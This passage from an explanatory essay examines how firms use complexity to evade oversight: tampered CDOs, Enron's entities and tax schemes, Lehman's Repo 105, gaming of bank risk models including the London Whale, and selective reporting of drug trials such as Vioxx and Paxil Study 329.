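The argument depends on the unproven assumption that no efficient algorithm can tell a random graph from one in which somebody has planted a dense cluster of this kind. Many computer scientists believe this, and some have proposed building encryption on it. But it is a more specialised conjecture than P ≠ NP, and *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary published with the 2011 article, warns that it could be false. A better algorithm would reduce the losses that Arora and colleagues calculate.

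The harm from tampering also depends on the type of CDO. The calculation above uses CDOs that pay all or nothing. In the more common kind, where defaults past the threshold gradually reduce the payment, the paper finds that tampering still hurts buyers, but never by more than the lemons themselves would have cost. Tampering is more dangerous in a CDO built out of other CDOs. In the all-or-nothing version of these, a trap can wipe out almost the entire payment.

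Readers of the blog post objected that a problem that becomes impossible to solve as it grows may still be manageable at the size of real deals, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. Barak replied that he and his co-authors had not studied derivatives actually in use. He expected real ones to be harder to check, and pointed out that in practice people relied on simulations that would miss a planted cluster. His reply is plausible, but it is not evidence that any bank planted one. The 2011 article mentions a real allegation of cherry-picking, which involved no mathematical disguise. In 2010 the SEC alleged that Goldman Sachs had let a hedge fund that was betting against a CDO help choose its mortgages, without telling the buyers. The buyers lost almost $1 billion.

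The victim in the model is also an investor, whereas a regulator may have the power to demand the bank's own grading of its loans. Anyone with a list of the lemon classes can find the tampering by counting how many are in each contract, unless the bank keeps no such list or destroys it. So the gap is usually easier to treat as a lack of data than as a lack of skill, even though all the contracts are public. Waiting for the defaults does not always help either. If good classes default at rates between 20% and 80%, and lemon classes at rates between 50% and 80%, the ranges overlap so much that buyers may be unable to prove tampering even after they have lost their money.

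An ordinary CDO is easy to rig because its payment depends on a simple count of defaults, which about √*D* bad loans can shift. Arora and colleagues propose payment formulas that a seller could shift only by using many more bad loans, which would make the cluster dense enough for known algorithms to find. They claim this only for their simplified setting and leave the construction to a later paper. They also mention having a trusted public authority supply the random numbers that decide which loan goes where, but real sellers have other constraints on how they build a pool.

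### Enron's partnerships and tax schemes

Enron, a Houston energy trader, reported revenue of $101 billion for 2000 and filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Two months later, a committee of its board led by the law school dean William Powers published a report on its investigation. The Powers report deals mainly with special-purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships set up to hold particular assets or debts. Under the accounting practice of the time, Enron could leave such an entity's debts out of its own accounts if an independent investor controlled the entity and had put in at least 3% of its capital. The outside investment in a partnership called Chewco fell short of 3%. In November 2001, Enron corrected its accounts for this and a related error, which raised its reported debt for 2000 by about $630 million.

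The Raptors, four entities that Enron set up in 2000, were harder to follow. Enron owned shares in other companies and had already counted their rise in value as profit. To protect that profit, it had the Raptors promise to pay if the shares fell. But the Raptors' ability to pay depended mostly on Enron's own stock, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. When its stock and the other companies' shares both fell, the Raptors could not pay, and Enron restructured them to avoid admitting it. The Powers report found that the Raptors kept almost $1 billion of losses out of Enron's results in little more than a year.

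Enron disclosed some of these dealings in its filings, which mentioned transactions with partnerships run by a senior officer. He was its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. The Powers report judged that the notes did not convey what the transactions were. It also concluded that many of them were meant to make the accounts look good rather than to transfer risk, which is the clearest sign that the complexity was deliberate. The Raptors would have stopped being useful if Enron had described them honestly in one sentence. But complexity doesn't fully explain why the SEC failed to notice. Senate investigators found in 2002 that the agency had not reviewed any of Enron's annual reports for the three years before the collapse.

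The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) examined Enron continually. Staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation (2003) reported that the agency had kept Enron in its programme for the largest taxpayers since 1989. By early 2003, however, it had finished examining the company's returns only up to 1995. Enron paid no federal income tax for 1996 to 1999, years in which it told shareholders it had made $2.3 billion and told the IRS it had lost $3 billion.

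Between 1995 and its bankruptcy, Enron carried out twelve large tax-driven transactions. Several deducted one loss twice. In a simplified version, a parent company gives a subsidiary $60 million in cash, and the subsidiary takes on $50 million of the parent's future pension payments. The parent then sells the subsidiary's shares for the $10 million they are now worth and claims a $50 million loss. The subsidiary deducts the same $50 million when it pays the pensions. Other schemes moved the recorded cost of assets that cannot be written off against tax, such as shares, onto assets that can, such as buildings. Enron's managers had come to treat the tax department as a source of profit, because Enron could record the expected tax savings as income immediately.

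CBS News' *'Eye-Popping' Enron Pay Deals* reported a congressional committee's finding that Enron's schemes were complex enough to overwhelm the IRS. Even with Enron cooperating, the committee's staff spent a year investigating, going through more than 140 boxes of documents, interviewing 46 people and writing 2,700 pages. The IRS had too few resources, and each new transaction made the shortage worse. It also lacked some of the authority it needed, since the committee recommended that Congress change the law in several ways, including to curtail duplicated losses.

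Counting subsidiaries is a poor test of whether a firm is deliberately complex. The most quoted figure about Enron is its 441 entities in the Cayman Islands, which have never had a corporate income tax. But the Joint Committee on Taxation found that most of these entities were inactive shells and largely irrelevant to Enron's tax bill.

### Repo 105

Lehman Brothers hid debt with a device that is simple to explain. Investment banks borrow cash for short periods through repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a bank hands over bonds for cash and agrees to buy them back some days later at a slightly higher price. Accountants normally treat this as a loan, so the bonds stay on the bank's balance sheet and the cash it owes appears as a debt.

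In a Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash, more than lenders normally asked for. Knowledge at Wharton traces the device to an accounting rule called FAS 140, under which a firm still controlled the bonds if it had enough cash to buy back nearly all of them. Lehman argued that $100 could not buy back $105 of bonds, so it had given up control and could record a sale. It used the cash to pay off other debts, so for seven to ten days both the bonds and the debts were missing from its balance sheet. After the quarter ended, it borrowed again and bought the bonds back.

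This mattered because investors were watching Lehman's leverage, the ratio of its assets to its own capital. For a firm with $25 billion of capital, removing $50 billion of assets lowers the ratio by two, for example from 14 to 12. The bankruptcy court's examiner found in *Report of Examiner Anton R. Valukas* that Lehman removed $38.6 billion at the end of the last quarter of 2007, $49.1 billion at the end of the first quarter of 2008 and $50.4 billion at the end of the second.

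Repo 105 shows all the signs of deliberate complexity. The transactions cost more than ordinary repos, and Valukas found that they had no business purpose except to shrink the balance sheet. Their use rose sharply at quarter ends. Lehman could not find an American law firm to give an opinion that they were true sales, so it moved bonds from its US companies to its London one and relied on an English firm's opinion under English law. Lehman stated in its financial statements that it treated all repos as loans. One executive called Repo 105 "another drug we r on" in an email. Lehman's financial controller said there was "no substance to the transactions" and warned two successive chief financial officers about the damage if the public found out.

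Lehman had rules limiting its use of Repo 105. One capped the total, another required some use throughout the month, and a third held quarter-end use to 120% of the average. Valukas saw no reason for them except to keep the transactions from attracting notice. Lehman broke them anyway, and its use was about double its $25 billion cap in each of the first two quarters of 2008.

Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, knew about Repo 105, but government regulators and Lehman's board did not. The regulators lacked data that would have been easy to get. A Lehman employee noted in an email that the firm's balance sheet was larger during the month than at the end of it. A supervisor who had asked for the daily average as well as the quarter-end figure would have seen a difference of tens of billions of dollars, without reading a contract or understanding FAS 140. Valukas did not decide whether Lehman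 had technically complied with FAS 140. He considered the question beside the point, because accounts can follow a rule and still mislead.

### Burying the regulator

A firm can also overwhelm an agency with information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this "information capture" in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), meaning that a party gains control of a decision through the volume of information it supplies and the effort needed to process it. Unlike in ordinary regulatory capture, the officials may be entirely loyal to the public but have no time to think the information through.

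Wagner's explanation begins with the courts. When a US agency proposes a rule, anyone can send comments, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency ignored an important one, so the agency has to read everything. A company that may want to sue later has good reason to raise every possible point in as much technical detail as it can, and comments, unlike court briefs, have no length limit. Groups with less money give up, so officials hear mostly from one side. In a later study of 90 air-pollution rules, Wagner and two colleagues found that industry had sent about four-fifths of the comments and public interest groups about 4%. Those figures show that industry dominated the record, but not that it wrote at length in order to exhaust anyone.

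### The ordinary reasons for complexity

Firms often reply that their customers and the law make their affairs complicated, and much of the time they are right. A CDO is more complicated than a mortgage because it solves a real problem between a seller who knows the loans and a buyer who doesn't. Enron had about 250 foreign entities attached to working businesses, and a company that operates pipelines and power stations in many countries needs local subsidiaries. Wagner's commenters may write at length because the law penalises them for leaving something out. Some things are hard to understand even though nobody set out to make them so, such as AI systems whose workings even their developers cannot interpret.

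Rules also produce complexity directly. The 3% test and FAS 140 both drew a precise line, so lawyers knew exactly what to build. A vaguer standard, such as "the accounts must reflect who bears the risk", is harder to design around, but it leaves honest firms less sure of what the law requires. Regulators face a similar choice between simple and detailed rules for bank capital.

Research on products for ordinary savers suggests that banks also use complexity to attract buyers, a motive that has little to do with regulators. In *Catering to Investors Through Security Design*, Claire Célérier and Boris Vallée (2017) studied about 55,000 structured products that banks sold to households in 17 European countries between 2002 and 2010. A typical product might pay 8% a year if a share index stays above a certain level, and less or nothing if it doesn't. Célérier and Vallée measured complexity from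 the payoff formula, for example by counting its features, and found that it rose over the period. The more complex products advertised higher returns, earned the banks larger margins and more often exposed buyers to losses. Banks offered more of them when interest rates were low and savers wanted higher returns.

It is hard to see why savers' needs would keep getting more complicated just when interest rates fell. More likely, banks added conditions because these allowed a high advertised rate and made products hard to compare. A bank could still argue that a complicated product costs more to design and hedge, which would justify part of the margin. Any regulator could read the formulas in the sales documents, so the complexity was aimed at the customer. A regulator that looked only for secrets would have found nothing wrong.

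## Bank risk models: capital rules that rest on the banks' own calculations

Bank regulators deliberately complicated their rule on how much capital a bank must have, and in doing so let banks do part of the calculation themselves. Capital is money shareholders put into the bank or left there, which the bank never has to repay. A bank that lends out €100 million, with €92 million from depositors and €8 million from shareholders, can lose €8 million before its depositors are at risk.

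Shareholders usually want a bank to have less capital than the public would like. If the bank earns the same profit on €4 million of their money instead of €8 million, their return doubles. If the loans go bad, deposit insurance or a government rescue covers much of the loss beyond their stake. Governments therefore set a minimum level of capital, following standards from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres.

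The committee's first standard, Basel I (1988), set minimum capital at 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. Each type of asset had a fixed weight: 100% for a loan to a company, 50% for a home mortgage and zero for a loan to the government of a rich country. A bank lending €10 million to a company needed €800,000 of capital, and €400,000 for the same amount in home mortgages.

A fixed weight requires the same capital against a loan to any company, so if a sound manufacturer pays 4% interest and a shaky one pays 7%, the bank has a reason to prefer the shaky one. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, addressed this by letting a bank use its own estimate of each borrower's risk. The bank had lent to these companies for years and knew them better than any official did. Supervisors had to approve each model first, which was a large job. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) note in *The Limits of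 Model-Based Regulation* that many banks have more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, all needing constant recalibration. Supervisors were delegating part of their work to the banks, much as an aviation authority lets an aircraft maker's engineers do some of its checking.

### One loan, two estimates

The most important number a bank supplies is the probability that the borrower will default within a year. The Basel formula uses it to estimate the loss in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse, and sets the capital to cover the part of that loss above what the bank expects in an average year.

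A bank that lends €10 million to a company needs about €739,000 of capital if it estimates the probability of default at 1%, and about €557,000 if it estimates 0.5%. These figures use the formula's standard assumptions that the loan has two and a half years to run and that the bank would lose 45% of it in a default. With €10 million of capital, the bank can make about €135 million of such loans at the first estimate and about €180 million at the second.

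A supervisor would struggle to tell which estimate is right. If the bank has 200 borrowers like this one, it should expect two defaults a year at 1% and one at 0.5%. Even if 0.5% is correct and defaults are independent, two or more companies will default in about one year in four. Telling the two estimates apart takes many years of data, and a bank using the lower one needs less capital in the meantime. Understating the estimate saves proportionally more capital on the safest borrowers, who default least often. Halving an estimate of 1% cuts the required capital by a quarter, and halving an estimate of 0.1% cuts it by a third.

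### What the loan records show

Behn and colleagues tested the estimates without waiting for defaults. German supervisors approved models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a company might have a loan from one bank whose estimate already determined the capital required, and a loan from another bank whose estimate did not yet. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year. Using loan records from Germany's central bank up to 2012, Behn and colleagues compared the two estimates for the same company in the same year.

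Banks' estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower for loans where the estimates affected capital requirements than for loans where they did not. By the study's calculation, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Actual losses and interest rates on these loans were similar or higher, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk when they priced the loans. If supervisors had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, the banks in the study would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

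The evidence that banks deliberately understated risk is indirect. Understatement was greater at banks that were short of capital and where the rules left the bank more discretion. But when a bank moved an existing loan onto the model, its estimate for the borrower did not change significantly. The gap between estimated and actual defaults was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about one point in 2010. So bankers probably did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers. It is more likely that they stopped recording bad news that couldn't be put into numbers, such as a loan officer's doubts about a finance director, which an audit could not recover later.

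In a syndicated loan, several banks lend to one borrower together, and each makes its own estimate of the risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used American data to compare these estimates and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. This held even when they compared a bank with itself at different times. Across a portfolio, the difference in the probability of default could reach one percentage point, enough to raise a typical portfolio's capital ratio by as much as a third. In the 2018 version, Plosser and Santos also found that the low-capital banks' estimates did less to explain the interest rates on the loans, so they were less informative as well as lower.

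Banks' risk estimates also differ for innocent reasons. A Federal Reserve comparison of nine banks rating the same loans found large differences in their estimated probabilities of default, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, traced some of the disagreement over syndicated loans to differences in credit models and private information about the borrower. A low estimate from one bank is therefore weak evidence of manipulation. Estimates that fall when a bank's capital falls are stronger evidence, and a supervisor who collects every bank's estimates can look for that pattern without understanding any of the models.

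### Trading risk and a weak penalty

For their trading, banks report value at risk (VaR), which is the loss they expect to exceed on only a few days. For capital purposes the threshold is one day in a hundred. In simplified form, the Basel II rule is

capital = *k* × VaR

where *k* starts at 3 and rises towards 4 as the bank has more "exceptions", days in the past year on which it lost more than its VaR. An honest bank should have two or three a year.

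Suppose a bank's true VaR is €10 million, so it should have €30 million of capital, but it reports a VaR of €7 million. At first its requirement falls to €21 million. If its results follow a bell curve, it will have about 13 exceptions in a year, which raises *k* to the maximum of 4. Its requirement is then €28 million, still less than the €30 million it should have. The formula alone does not deter underreporting, so deterrence depends on the supervisor forcing the bank to fix its model or withdrawing approval for it.

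Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, compared banks' reported VaR with their later exceptions. When a bank's equity fell, it had substantially more exceptions in the next quarter, especially when the whole financial system was under stress. In a 2014 draft, they estimated that a fall of one standard deviation in equity tripled the exceptions. They argued that banks under-reported risk to save capital, using the fact that *k* does not rise with the first few exceptions, so the benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly at a known point.

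A bank can lower its VaR without falsifying anything, because it chooses how many years of price history to use and how to simulate losses, among other things. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on these choices by hand for *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* and found that banks with less capital tended to choose less conservative methods. Banks that used a less conservative simulation method reported lower market risk, although their actual risk was higher.

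### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives that a small team traded in London. One trader's positions were so large that others in the market called him the London Whale. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a 300-page report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on emails and recorded calls to reconstruct what happened.

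The traders worked for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Their portfolio, which the bank described as a hedge, grew from a net notional value of $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011, and to $157 billion by the end of March 2012. In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. The bank temporarily raised the bank-wide limit, and at the end of the month it adopted a new VaR model for the office. The new model cut the office's measured risk overnight from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach and gave the traders room to buy more.

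JPMorgan's own inquiry later found that staff ran the model by copying and pasting data between spreadsheets. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. For a rate that rises from 100 to 110, the correct answer is 10 divided by 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 10 divided by 210, or 4.8%. The mistake halved the apparent volatility in that part of the calculation, which lowered the VaR. The bank's model review group had approved the model under pressure from the investment office to hurry.

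Nobody has shown that the arithmetic error was deliberate, but the bank had little reason to look for an error that helped it. In February another model, used for part of the capital charge, projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A risk manager in the investment office dismissed the result as "garbage", but it was almost exactly right. In May the bank went back to the old VaR model, and its published figure for the office's average VaR in the first quarter rose from $67 million to $129 million.

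According to the subcommittee, JPMorgan did not tell its main federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), that the portfolio had grown tenfold in 2011 and tripled in 2012. The bank left the portfolio's results out of routine reports and answered questions with general assurances. The traders also overvalued their positions, and the bank later restated its first-quarter results by $660 million.

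But the OCC could have acted on what it did receive. The bank's reports showed hundreds of breaches of risk limits. Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* reported that, at the Senate hearing, an OCC official agreed that the new risk measure should have been a red flag, and officials said they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier. The subcommittee also found that the agency failed to notice when some monthly reports stopped arriving. The bank withheld the size of the positions, but the OCC also failed to follow up the warnings it had. Better mathematicians would not have helped much with either problem, because an official who knew that the portfolio had tripled while its reported risk had halved would have had enough to start asking questions.

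The OCC learned how serious the problem was from outside the bank. Hedge funds on the other side of the trades could see that someone was distorting prices, and in April 2012 Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the trader. Even after these reports, the OCC at first accepted the bank's assurances. In September 2013 four American and British regulators fined JPMorgan about $920 million. The bank, which made more than $21 billion in profit in 2012, survived easily, but a smaller bank with the same model might not have.

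### Rules that need no model

If supervisors can't check a bank's models, they can write rules that depend less on those models. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, argued for this in a 2012 speech, *The dog and the frisbee*. He said that simple rules often beat elaborate ones when the future is uncertain and data are scarce. He showed that, among about 100 large banks, a simple ratio of capital to total assets at the end of 2006 had separated the banks that later failed from the survivors better than the risk-weighted ratio had.

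He recommended more scepticism about internal models, standard risk weights for broad classes of asset, and equal standing for the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores their risk. Basel III, the post-crisis standard, sets a minimum leverage ratio of 3%. A bank with €1,000 billion of assets must therefore have at least €30 billion of capital, even if its models put its risk-weighted assets at only €200 billion, for which an 8% requirement would be €16 billion. James Kwak argues in *Simple or Complex?* that a leverage limit is generally easier to monitor and harder to game. Banks can still game it, as Lehman showed with Repo 105.

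Rehm, who interviewed him for *U.K.'s Haldane*, reported that Haldane was offering banks simpler rules and less intrusive oversight in exchange for reforms to their structure, and that he thought people on several sides had taken only the parts of the proposal they liked.

Another device, the output floor, keeps the models but limits what a bank can gain from them. Under the version the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the total under standard weights. The €10 million loan needs €800,000 of capital under a standard weight of 100%, so a floor applied to that loan alone would be €580,000. Cutting the estimated default probability from 1% to 0.5% would still lower the required capital by €159,000, but any further cut would not lower it. To enforce the floor, the supervisor needs to know the type of each asset and the standard weights,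 but does not have to understand the model.

The main objection to simple capital rules, and the one that led to Basel II, is that they encourage banks to take more risk. If every loan in a category needs the same capital, a bank earns most by filling the category with its riskiest borrowers. A leverage ratio extends this problem across categories, because it requires as much capital for a government bond as for a loan to a start-up. A bank constrained by the ratio therefore has a reason to sell its bonds and lend to start-ups. This is a sound argument against using a leverage ratio alone, but a ratio used together with risk weights mainly affects banks whose models produce very low weights.

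The German evidence also weakens the argument for going back to the models. Behn and colleagues found that banks using models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, especially to companies they rated as safe, as the reform intended. But the banks underestimated defaults most for those companies, and the new loans were at least as risky as loans under the simpler rules, even though banks held much less capital against them. Only large banks could afford the models, so the reform helped them take business from small ones. Behn and colleagues did not calculate whether the extra lending was worth the cost.

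### The rules in 2026

The EU has kept internal models and added the floor. Its rules took effect in January 2025 and raise the floor in steps, from 50% that year to 55% in 2026 and 72.5% in 2030. Concessions for some mortgages and for companies without credit ratings last longer. Banks may no longer use their own estimates of how much they would lose when a large company defaults. The EU has postponed its new rules for trading risk to 2027. The UK's version is due to start on 1 January 2027 with a floor of 60%, rising to 72.5% in 2030. The UK's new rules for banks' own trading models are due in January 2028.

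American regulators propose to go further and drop internal models for credit risk. The largest US banks now calculate their capital twice, once with standard weights and once with their own models, and the stricter result applies. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Regulators Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026) explains that the agencies' March 2026 proposals would replace this with a single standardised calculation. Banks could still make some use of their own models for trading, under what Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026) calls a "more restrictive hybrid approach", and the largest banks would still have to meet a leverage ratio. The Federal Reserve also tests the largest banks with its own models, under rules it revised on 30 September (Federal Reserve, 2026).

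The capital proposals were still awaiting a final decision in late July, when the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) appeared. The replacement is complex, with proposals running to more than 1,500 pages. The agencies estimate, according to Holland & Knight, that the package would reduce the capital the largest banks must hold by up to 4.8%. Taking the calculation away from the banks would stop them from shading it in their favor, but their required capital would still depend on the standard weights regulators set, and banks can lobby over those in public.

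## Drug trials whose data the sponsor holds: Vioxx, Paxil and Tamiflu

A drug company, like a bank with its own risk model, produces the figures its regulator relies on. But the FDA, the US medicines regulator, also sees the data and analysis behind those figures. It had much of the unfavourable evidence on Vioxx, Paxil and Tamiflu years before most doctors did.

### How a trial becomes a journal article

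The company that pays for a trial, called the sponsor, first writes a protocol that sets out how many patients will take part, what they will take and for how long, and which measurement, called the primary outcome, will decide whether the drug worked. Each patient is randomly assigned either the drug or a comparison treatment, which may be an older drug or a placebo. Ideally, neither patients nor doctors know who is taking which. The doctors, who may work at dozens of hospitals, record each visit on a case report form and send the forms to the sponsor. The sponsor's staff give every side effect a standard label, build a database and calculate the results.

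Each hospital has only its own patients' records, while the sponsor has the records of every patient in the trial and, under the usual contract, owns the database. Even the professors who sign the journal article may know only what the sponsor shows them. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* gives the example of Advantage, a trial of the painkiller Vioxx whose published results left out some of the patients who died. The article's first author, Jeffrey Lisse, told a reporter that Vioxx's maker, Merck, had designed, paid for and run the trial, and had sent him the first draft to edit.

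The regulator receives a clinical study report on each trial, which can run to thousands of pages. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) describes these reports as the most complete record of a trial and notes that regulators and companies have historically kept them confidential. The FDA also gets data on individual patients, and its statisticians, who are paid partly from industry fees, reanalyse it. A journal gets an article of perhaps ten pages, if the sponsor decides to submit one. A family doctor may read the summary of that article, the drug's label (its FDA-approved prescribing information) and whatever a sales representative leaves behind.

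### Vioxx and the three missing heart attacks

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999. Older painkillers for arthritis can cause stomach bleeding, and Merck hoped to show that Vioxx was gentler. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* describes Merck's VIGOR trial, in which 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach and gut problems, but more heart attacks. The *New England Journal of Medicine* article on the trial, published in November 2000, reported heart attacks in 0.4% of patients on Vioxx (17 patients) and 0.1% on naproxen (4 patients).

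The article suggested that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does, and that Vioxx did no harm. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not rule out this explanation. But if Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have prevented about three-quarters of heart attacks (1 − 4/17), which is more than aspirin does. With so few heart attacks, chance might account for part of the difference. A standard calculation puts the true risk on Vioxx at about 1.4 to 12.6 times the risk on naproxen. At the low end, naproxen would only have to prevent about 30% of heart attacks, which is believable.

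The article left out three more heart attacks, all in patients taking Vioxx. Including them raises the low end of the range to about 1.7, so naproxen would have had to prevent just over 40% of heart attacks. They also undercut the article's claim that the extra risk was confined to patients who should already have been taking aspirin for their hearts, because none of the three was in that group. In December 2005 the journal's editors published an "expression of concern", a formal warning to readers, and wrote that two Merck employees who co-wrote the article had known about the three heart attacks months before publication. Merck replied that they had happened after the date it had set in advance for counting heart problems. But the trial had kept counting stomach problems, where Vioxx looked better, for another month.

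The FDA already knew about the three cases because Merck had reported them, and the agency discussed VIGOR's heart results at a public meeting in February 2001. Outsiders could then use the agency's files, which contained information that doctors relying on the journal would have missed. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, a 2002 analysis that included unpublished VIGOR data from FDA reports found a statistically significant increase in serious clots among patients on Vioxx.

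The finding did not reach the label until April 2002. The FDA could keep a new drug off the market, but it could not dictate the wording of the label once the drug was on sale. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told a Senate committee in 2005 that the agency had to negotiate the language with the company. It could have threatened to take Vioxx off the market, but that was a drastic step for a drug millions of people were using. The negotiations ended with a precaution on the label instead of a more prominent warning. The FDA's limited legal power doesn't fully explain its slowness, though. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that scientists urged the agency to ask Merck for further safety trials and that it did not.

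The FDA did lack data on deaths in trials testing whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal, who studied company documents released in litigation, reported in 2008 that Merck had pooled two of these trials in April 2001. It found 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 on placebo, nearly three times the death rate. Merck did not give the FDA this analysis at the time. Its July safety report used another method, tied to the time patients spent on treatment, which narrowed the gap in death rates to 2.7% against 1.6%. The FDA asked questions about the July figures that December, but it was working from the analysis that made the drug look safer. Merck disputed Psaty and Kronmal's criticism.

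Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004. Nissen (2006) recounts in *ADAPT* that the company had been testing whether the drug could prevent growths in the colon, and that the board monitoring patients' safety recommended stopping the trial because those on Vioxx had significantly more heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, so the difference could not be explained by naproxen protecting the heart.

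Estimates of the total number of heart attacks and other cardiovascular events are fairly close, but estimates of deaths differ widely. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives figures of about 100,000 unnecessary heart attacks in the United States and about 10,000 deaths. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites an estimate by David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and his colleagues of up to 120,000 cardiovascular events, of which 40,000 to 60,000 were fatal. The death estimates differ mainly because the first is based on about a tenth of the victims dying and the second on between a third and a half dying.

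### Paxil and Study 329

In Study 329, the company now called GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) tested its antidepressant Paxil (paroxetine) on adolescents. For eight weeks, 275 patients aged 12 to 18 with major depression took Paxil, a placebo, or an older antidepressant called imipramine (Psychiatric News, *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?*). The 2001 article on the trial in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry* called Paxil "generally well tolerated and effective" (quoted in Doshi 2015).

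Paxil had not beaten the placebo on any of the outcomes in the protocol. The article emphasised others that the researchers had added later. Adding outcomes makes a false success more likely, because by convention a result counts as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. If a drug does nothing and a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks significant is

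1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Measures of depression tend to move together, so the real figure would be lower than this, but still well above 5%.

In 2015 independent researchers published *Restoring Study 329*, a new analysis that followed the original protocol. Scores on a standard depression scale fell by 10.7 points on Paxil, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. Differences at least that large would appear by chance about one time in five if the three treatments were equally effective. The researchers also found clinically significant increases in harm, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour among patients on Paxil.

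To find those harms, the researchers had to read the case report forms, about 77,000 pages of which GSK had posted with names removed. They read the forms for 34% of the patients, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, and reclassified as suicidal some events that GSK had labelled changeable mood. One of the researchers, Jon Jureidini, told IFLScience that 11 patients on Paxil had engaged in suicidal or self-harming behaviour, compared with one on placebo. He also complained that the way GSK gave access to the forms made them much harder to examine. Reclassifying events takes judgement, and several members of the group had already criticised the 2001 article, but they published their reasons and other researchers can ask for the same forms.

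The FDA knew before the reanalysis that the trial had failed, because GSK had told the agency so, and in 2002 the agency agreed. It also agreed that the label need not describe the company's failed trials in children, reasoning that trials of antidepressants often fail even when the drug works. The FDA never approved Paxil for adolescents, but American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses, and the published evidence encouraged them to. In 2003 the FDA first warned against giving Paxil to children and adolescents with depression, and it later required the makers of antidepressants to put its strongest warning on the label. *Perspectives on the Efficacy of Antidepressants for Child and Adolescent Depression* reports that researchers in Britain got data from six unpublished trials of antidepressants in young people by working with the country's medicines regulator.

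New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004, and as a result the company had to start posting its trial results online. Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* that this let outsiders analyse every trial of Paxil that GSK had sponsored. In 2012 GSK paid $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges over several drugs, including unlawful promotion of Paxil for adolescents.

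The journal was slower, attaching an expression of concern to the article only on 30 September 2025, after a critic had sued (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil "Study 329" earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). A judge has since dismissed the lawsuit. A letter of complaint, *NLM complaint* (2026), alleges that the journal's own reviewers had questioned both the efficacy claims and the reporting of side effects before publication. The letter's writer is a party to the dispute, so the allegation needs independent confirmation.

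### Counting the trials that went missing

To find out how common problems like those in Study 329 were, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues used the FDA's files. A company must report all its later-stage trials to get a drug approved, and the agency receives each protocol before the trial begins, so the company can't easily hide a trial or change its primary outcome. The FDA publishes its reviewers' reports after approval, but earlier researchers sometimes had to use freedom-of-information law to get such material. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* describes how one team used the law to obtain data from 38 trials behind the approval of six antidepressants, and only 43% of those trials favoured the drug.

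In 2008 Turner's team compared the FDA's verdicts on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what journals had published about them. The FDA judged about half of the trials positive, but 94% of the published ones looked positive. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four newer drugs in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022).

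| | 12 older drugs (approved 1987–2002) | 4 newer drugs (approved 2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Patients | 12,564 | 13,747 |
| Trials the FDA did not judge positive | 37 | 15 |
| Of those, trials that journals reported as such | 4 (11%) | 7 (47%) |
| Average effect in FDA data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The effects are in standard deviations. If one standard deviation in patients' scores is 8 points, the older drugs beat placebo by about 3.3 points in the journals and 2.5 points in the FDA's data. The average covers drugs that differed widely. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, all the trials of fluoxetine (Prozac) were published, while 67% of the bupropion trials were not.

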